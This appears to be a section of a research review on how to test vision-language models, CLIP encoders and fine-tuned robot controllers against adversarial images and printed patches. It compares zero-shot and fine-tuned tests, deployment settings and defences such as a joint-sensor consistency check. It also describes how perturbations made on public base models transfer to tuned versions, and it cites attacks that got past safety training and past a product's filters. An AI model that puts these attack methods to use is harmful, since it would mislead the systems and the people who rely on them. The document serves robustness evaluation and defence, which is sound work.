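Two more versions of the model would help explain the results. One, tuned on unaltered proxy images, would separate the effect of the attacks in $R_{01}$ from that of the extra training images. The other, adversarially trained on the proxy dataset and then fine-tuned on the task in the ordinary way, would show how much protection remains when a developer adapts a robust model without further adversarial training.

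Each version needs the strongest attack that the testers can find for it, which won't always be the same attack. They could run several losses and starting points against every version, then show each altered image to all the other versions as well. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the full collection of attacks and $\delta_{i,a}$ the change that attack $a$ makes to image $i$, the score for version $v$ is

$$R_v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbf{1}\{f_v(x_i+\delta_{i,a})=y_i\}.$$

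The collection should include the unaltered image, which keeps robust accuracy from exceeding clean accuracy. Simple checks can reveal a broken attack. Accuracy should not rise with more steps or a larger budget, a direct attack should do at least as much damage as a transferred one, and a very large budget should bring accuracy to or near zero.

Attacking all six versions on 1,000 images each is feasible. Schlarmann and colleagues' staged attack averages 40 minutes per 200 images, so this would take about 20 hours for each task and budget, not counting the time to show the altered images to the other versions. Adversarial training takes more compute. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports about six days on four GPUs for a large CLIP encoder, but only ten hours on one GPU for a smaller one, so the smaller one would be the sensible place to start.

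## Which setup comes closer to deployment?

Zero-shot tests come closer to deployment when people use a released model for tasks that nobody can list in advance, and fine-tuned tests come closer when a company has adapted a model to one job. But most published tests of either kind leave out parts of the product that affect the result, such as its filters and image resizing. Many also assume an attacker who has the model's exact weights. A real attacker may have only the public model that the company started from, though several studies have found that this can be enough to do serious damage.

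The table describes four common kinds of deployment.

| Deployment | Weights in use | Questions and images | Plausible attacker | Around the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | The developer's released model | Whatever users send | Someone who posts images where assistants will read them | Image resizing, filters, the developer's instructions |
| Company's model for one task | A private version of a public or commercial model | One kind of question about one kind of image | An outsider who may have the base model | Input checks, human review of doubtful cases |
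| Frozen encoder in a larger product | A public encoder with private parts added | Several tasks on the same images | An outsider who has the exact encoder | Other models, a search index |
| Robot tuned for its site | A private version of a public controller | A few instructions in one workplace | Someone who can place an object in view | Joint sensors, speed limits, an emergency stop |

### A general assistant

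The case for zero-shot testing is strongest for a general assistant. Users may send it photographs of anything from a bus timetable to a circuit board, and no developer can collect training examples for every such request. Zero-shot tests also measure the released weights, which are what users get. Fine-tuning the assistant on a benchmark's training questions first would change those weights, so the score would apply to a model that users don't have.

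The strongest objection is that benchmarks are not a sample of what people ask. Suppose the benchmarks represent a share $s$ of real requests. Overall accuracy is then

$$A=s\,A_{\mathrm{test}}+(1-s)\,A_{\mathrm{rest}},$$

and the test gives no information about $A_{\mathrm{rest}}$. If the benchmarks represent 30% of requests and the model scores 80% on them, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but adding more benchmarks narrows the range only if they cover different requests. VizWiz is unusually close to real use because blind people took the photographs and asked the questions for their own purposes.

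An attacker is more likely to post an altered image on a website or in a product listing, where other people's assistants will come across it, than to attack their own assistant. Ordinary users have little reason to make their own assistants misread a photograph. Not knowing what other people will ask makes the attack harder but not impossible, since attacks computed with randomly chosen questions also lower accuracy on other questions.

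### A company's model for one task

Suppose an insurer tunes a multimodal language model to assess damage in photographs of cars. The main argument for fine-tuned testing is that the tuned model, rather than the released one, affects the insurer's customers. The earlier results for CLIP and the robot controller π0 support this argument, since they varied widely between tuned versions of the same model. The insurer therefore needs to test the exact version it plans to use, because a published score for someone else's tuned version is weak evidence about its own.

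The strongest objection to fine-tuned tests is that the test images usually come from the same source as the tuning images. The insurer's test set, for example, contains photos of last year's cars taken with last year's phones. A high score shows that the model has learned the task, but not that it can handle the new car designs or hail damage that may appear next year. Dividing the data by date or place instead of at random makes the test more realistic and takes little extra work. The wildlife dataset iWildCam does this by testing on images from cameras at new locations.

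Customers will also send things the insurer didn't plan for, such as a photograph of a dented boat. To find out how the tuned model responds, the insurer has to test it on unfamiliar images and questions, much as a zero-shot tester does with a released model.

Human review also changes the result. If the insurer sends every low-confidence case to an employee, blurred photographs may cause delays but few wrong payments, because blur tends to make a model less sure of its answer. Review protects less against a deliberate attack that makes the model confident in a wrong answer. A robustness score for the model alone would not reflect this difference.

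### Attacks computed on the public base model

Keeping the tuned weights private doesn't necessarily prevent an attack. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that images altered to fool one model fool a second model more often if the two are related by fine-tuning than if they were trained independently. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an attacker who has a public pretrained model but doesn't know the later task, the tuning data or the tuned weights, and who must use the same alteration on every image.

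Ban and Dong tested this on three public image models, each fine-tuned for ten classification tasks. The alteration made the tuned models misclassify most images on average, and nearly all when the model was a vision transformer, the type of network in many current encoders. Results varied a lot between tasks, and one model still classified most house numbers correctly.

These results probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve with a barely visible change. The budget was 0.05, or about 13/255, roughly three times the 4/255 used in many of the tests described earlier. The reported success rate is the error rate on altered images, so it includes images the model would have got wrong anyway. Ban and Dong also computed several versions of each alteration and reported the best result, but an attacker without the tuned model couldn't tell which version was best.

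Their explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes a network's later layers. The early layers detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any task, so they stay nearly the same and keep their weaknesses.

A simple inequality shows why a small amount of tuning may not help. Let $\phi_0$ be the public encoder and $\phi_1$ the tuned one, and let $x$ and $x'$ be the original and altered images. If tuning moves the vector of each image by at most $\gamma$, then

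$$\|\phi_1(x')-\phi_1(x)\|\ \ge\ \|\phi_0(x')-\phi_0(x)\|-2\gamma.$$

An alteration that moves an image's vector far in the public encoder must therefore also move it far in the tuned one, unless $\gamma$ is large. The answer may still stay the same, because the tuned classifier's output might not depend on the direction in which the vector moved.

More recent work has studied attackers who want a particular wrong answer. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed image alterations on public encoders, then tested them on versions of those encoders that had been fine-tuned together with a new classifier. The attack still succeeded on most images for all six encoders, although one was noticeably more resistant. Lei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had barely changed the encoders' weights.

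That may not be true of larger models. The six encoders were small networks trained on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. Lei and colleagues also attacked CLIP successfully, but apparently without fine-tuning it first. When Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, its features changed a great deal, so $\gamma$ can be large in practice.

The evidence for multimodal language models is mixed. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), a study of attempts to bypass safety training, reports that ordinary image attacks developed on the public Qwen2-VL rarely worked on its fine-tuned versions, but that an attack designed to allow for fine-tuning usually did. A company that tries only ordinary attacks from the base model could therefore conclude too easily that tuning has made its version safe. It can also attack the tuned model directly, since it has the weights or can ask the developer to run the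 test.

### A frozen encoder inside a larger product

When a developer puts a public encoder into a product without changing it, $\gamma$ is zero, and altering an image moves its vector by the same amount in the product as in the public encoder.

In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) altered images using only the encoder, with no labels or captions. The same altered image could disrupt systems for classification, image search, captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. In classification, at a perturbation budget of 2/255, the attack succeeded almost as often as standard attacks that used the correct labels. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) also found that such attacks transfer between tasks, datasets and models of different sizes.

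Here, a zero-shot test of the encoder examines the weights the product uses, but usually on a task the product doesn't perform. Silva and colleagues found that the attacks most harmful to classification and search were not the most harmful to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. A developer therefore can't use a classification score under one attack to predict which part of a product will fail first. Each part needs its own test, using attacks designed with that part in mind.

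The shared encoder has one advantage for the defender, since replacing it with a robust one could protect every part of the product at once. But this usually lowers scores on unaltered images, as the LLaVA experiments showed, and the parts built around the old encoder may need retraining.

### A robot tuned for its site

Robot models need to be tested after fine-tuning because the released model often can't control the robot arm being used at all. But success on LIBERO tasks fell sharply when objects swapped places, and staff at a real site will move things. A realistic test therefore runs the fine-tuned model in rearranged versions of the actual workplace.

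The plausible attacker is also different from the one in most image tests. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) assumes somebody who can place one printed patch in the robot's view but can't change its weights, training data, sensor readings or instructions. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) adds a further limit, since its attacker can observe only the first few frames of a task before designing the patch. If $M$ marks the pixels that the patch $p$ covers, the robot's camera image becomes

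$$\tilde x=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot p.$$

Patch attacks are limited in the area of $M$, not in how much they change each pixel, so robust accuracy at 4/255 gives little information about resistance to patches.

Patches designed on a public robot-control model can also work on models fine-tuned from it. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a further-tuned version of the public model OpenVLA, in simulation. Without a patch, a version tuned on all four of LIBERO's suites succeeded in nearly every trial. It succeeded in very few with a patch designed on an OpenVLA model that had already trained on one of those suites, and in less than half with a patch designed on the general OpenVLA model, which had trained on real-robot data but not on LIBERO. The damage therefore depends heavily on how similar the attacker's model is to the deployed one. Older patches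 did much less damage in both cases, so a tester who used only those would have thought the tuned robots fairly safe.

The rest of the robot can provide protection that a test of the model alone would miss. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, noticed that patches which work across tasks tend to disturb the model's features for the robot arm. A patch can't change the readings from the arm's joint sensors, so they used those readings as a check.

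Their program first calculates where the arm should appear in the image, from the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's position. It then gives each small region $k$ of the image a weight $\pi_k$ according to how strongly the model's features there resemble a robot. The weights add up to one. If $p_k$ is the centre of region $k$ and $R$ is the set of regions where the arm should be, the mismatch is

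$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,\min_{j\in R}\|p_k-p_j\|^2}.$$

$D$ is zero when all the robot-like features are in the expected place. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the program blocks out the regions that contribute most to the mismatch until $D$ falls again.

A real robot arm asked to put a toy duck in a bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 ordinary trials, but in only a quarter of trials with a patch in view. With the check, it succeeded in 16 of 20 patched trials. That is a clear improvement, although with so few trials the 95% interval for the protected success rate is about 56% to 94%. In simulation, the check made little difference to success when there was no patch, and it still detected attacks when the lighting or background changed. Patches designed to evade the check lost much of their effect.

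Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check might miss an attack that disturbs the features of an object instead of those of the arm. Controllers also differ in how vulnerable they are. OpenVLA failed almost completely under every patch the team tried in simulation, while π0 kept most of its performance under two of the three patches it was tested on.

### What tests of open weights say about a closed product

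Most robust-accuracy results in the CLIP literature come from white-box tests, in which the attacker has the model's weights. In research on multimodal language models, black-box tests, in which the attacker lacks the weights, are more common. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys 65 peer-reviewed studies, of which 36 used black-box attackers, 16 used white-box attackers, and 13 used partial access or a mixture. However, only 20 of the 65 were mainly about causing wrong answers. Most of the others were about bypassing safety training, taking control of the model or corrupting its training data.

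A white-box test of a model can set a lower limit on the robustness of a product that uses it, but only under a strict condition. Let $T$ be the product's image processing, such as resizing or compression. If $T$ always turns an allowed altered image into another image within the budget $\varepsilon$ of the original, then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(T(x+\delta))=y\}\ \ge\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\},$$

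because the attacker on the product has no images to choose from that the attacker on the bare model lacks. Compression and cropping often change pixels by more than 4/255 even without an attack, so real products will rarely meet this condition. The right-hand side is also only as reliable as the attack that estimated it.

Image processing unknown to the attacker can make a product much harder to attack than its bare weights, as Malik and colleagues found when they randomly changed LLaVA's input images. They call this a black-box setting, although the attacker had LLaVA's architecture, weights and gradients and lacked only the details of the processing. An attacker who can only send queries to a website has far less information, so results for the two settings shouldn't share a label without an explanation.

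Jiang and colleagues explain that commercial developers restrict access to their models, so outside researchers usually have to send queries or compute their attacks on a substitute such as CLIP. The advantage is that these tests can include the whole product. Jiang and colleagues cite work on Google's Bard in 2023 in which attacks got past its face detector and its filter for toxic content, neither of which was part of the language model.

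Black-box tests leave out attackers with better access, such as an employee or someone who has obtained leaked weights. They also make it hard to tell why an attack failed. The model may have been robust to the attack, the processing may have destroyed the alteration, or the substitute model may have been too different from the real one. If the company changes its filter, the result may no longer apply.

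A test in which every attack fails can still miss a success rate high enough to matter in deployment. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that $N$ attempts all fail is $(1-q)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the approximate upper limit $q\le 3/N$, so 200 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%. At a true rate of 0.5%, all 200 attempts would fail about 37% of the time, but an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Limits on how often someone can query a product may therefore matter as much as the robustness of its model.

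Closed models aren't necessarily more robust than open ones. *OpenRT* (2026), a safety-testing framework, tested 20 models and found the closed ones about as susceptible to its attacks as the open ones.

### One model in two products

A company can release the same weights as different products by changing the filters around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model without the classifiers that Anthropic added to Fable.

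If two products use the same model but only one filters its answers, a test of the model's weights alone would give both the same score. Testing the complete products might show a difference, but the usual accuracy score could make a helpful filter look harmful. Suppose a model answers questions about 100 altered images and gets 60 right. A filter then blocks 30 of the 40 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. Accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, although users now get 10 wrong answers instead of 40. A hospital might prefer the filtered product and a photo-sorting service the unfiltered one, so tests of complete products should report right, wrong and blocked answers separately.

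A customer that wants to apply a developer's robustness results to its own product needs to know which version of the model the developer tested, with which filters, and how the system processed the images. If the customer plans to fine-tune the model, it also needs to know whether the results still hold after fine-tuning. The developer can't test every customer's version, but it could fine-tune the model on a few sample tasks and publish scores on blurred, unusual and deliberately altered images, measured before and after fine-tuning.
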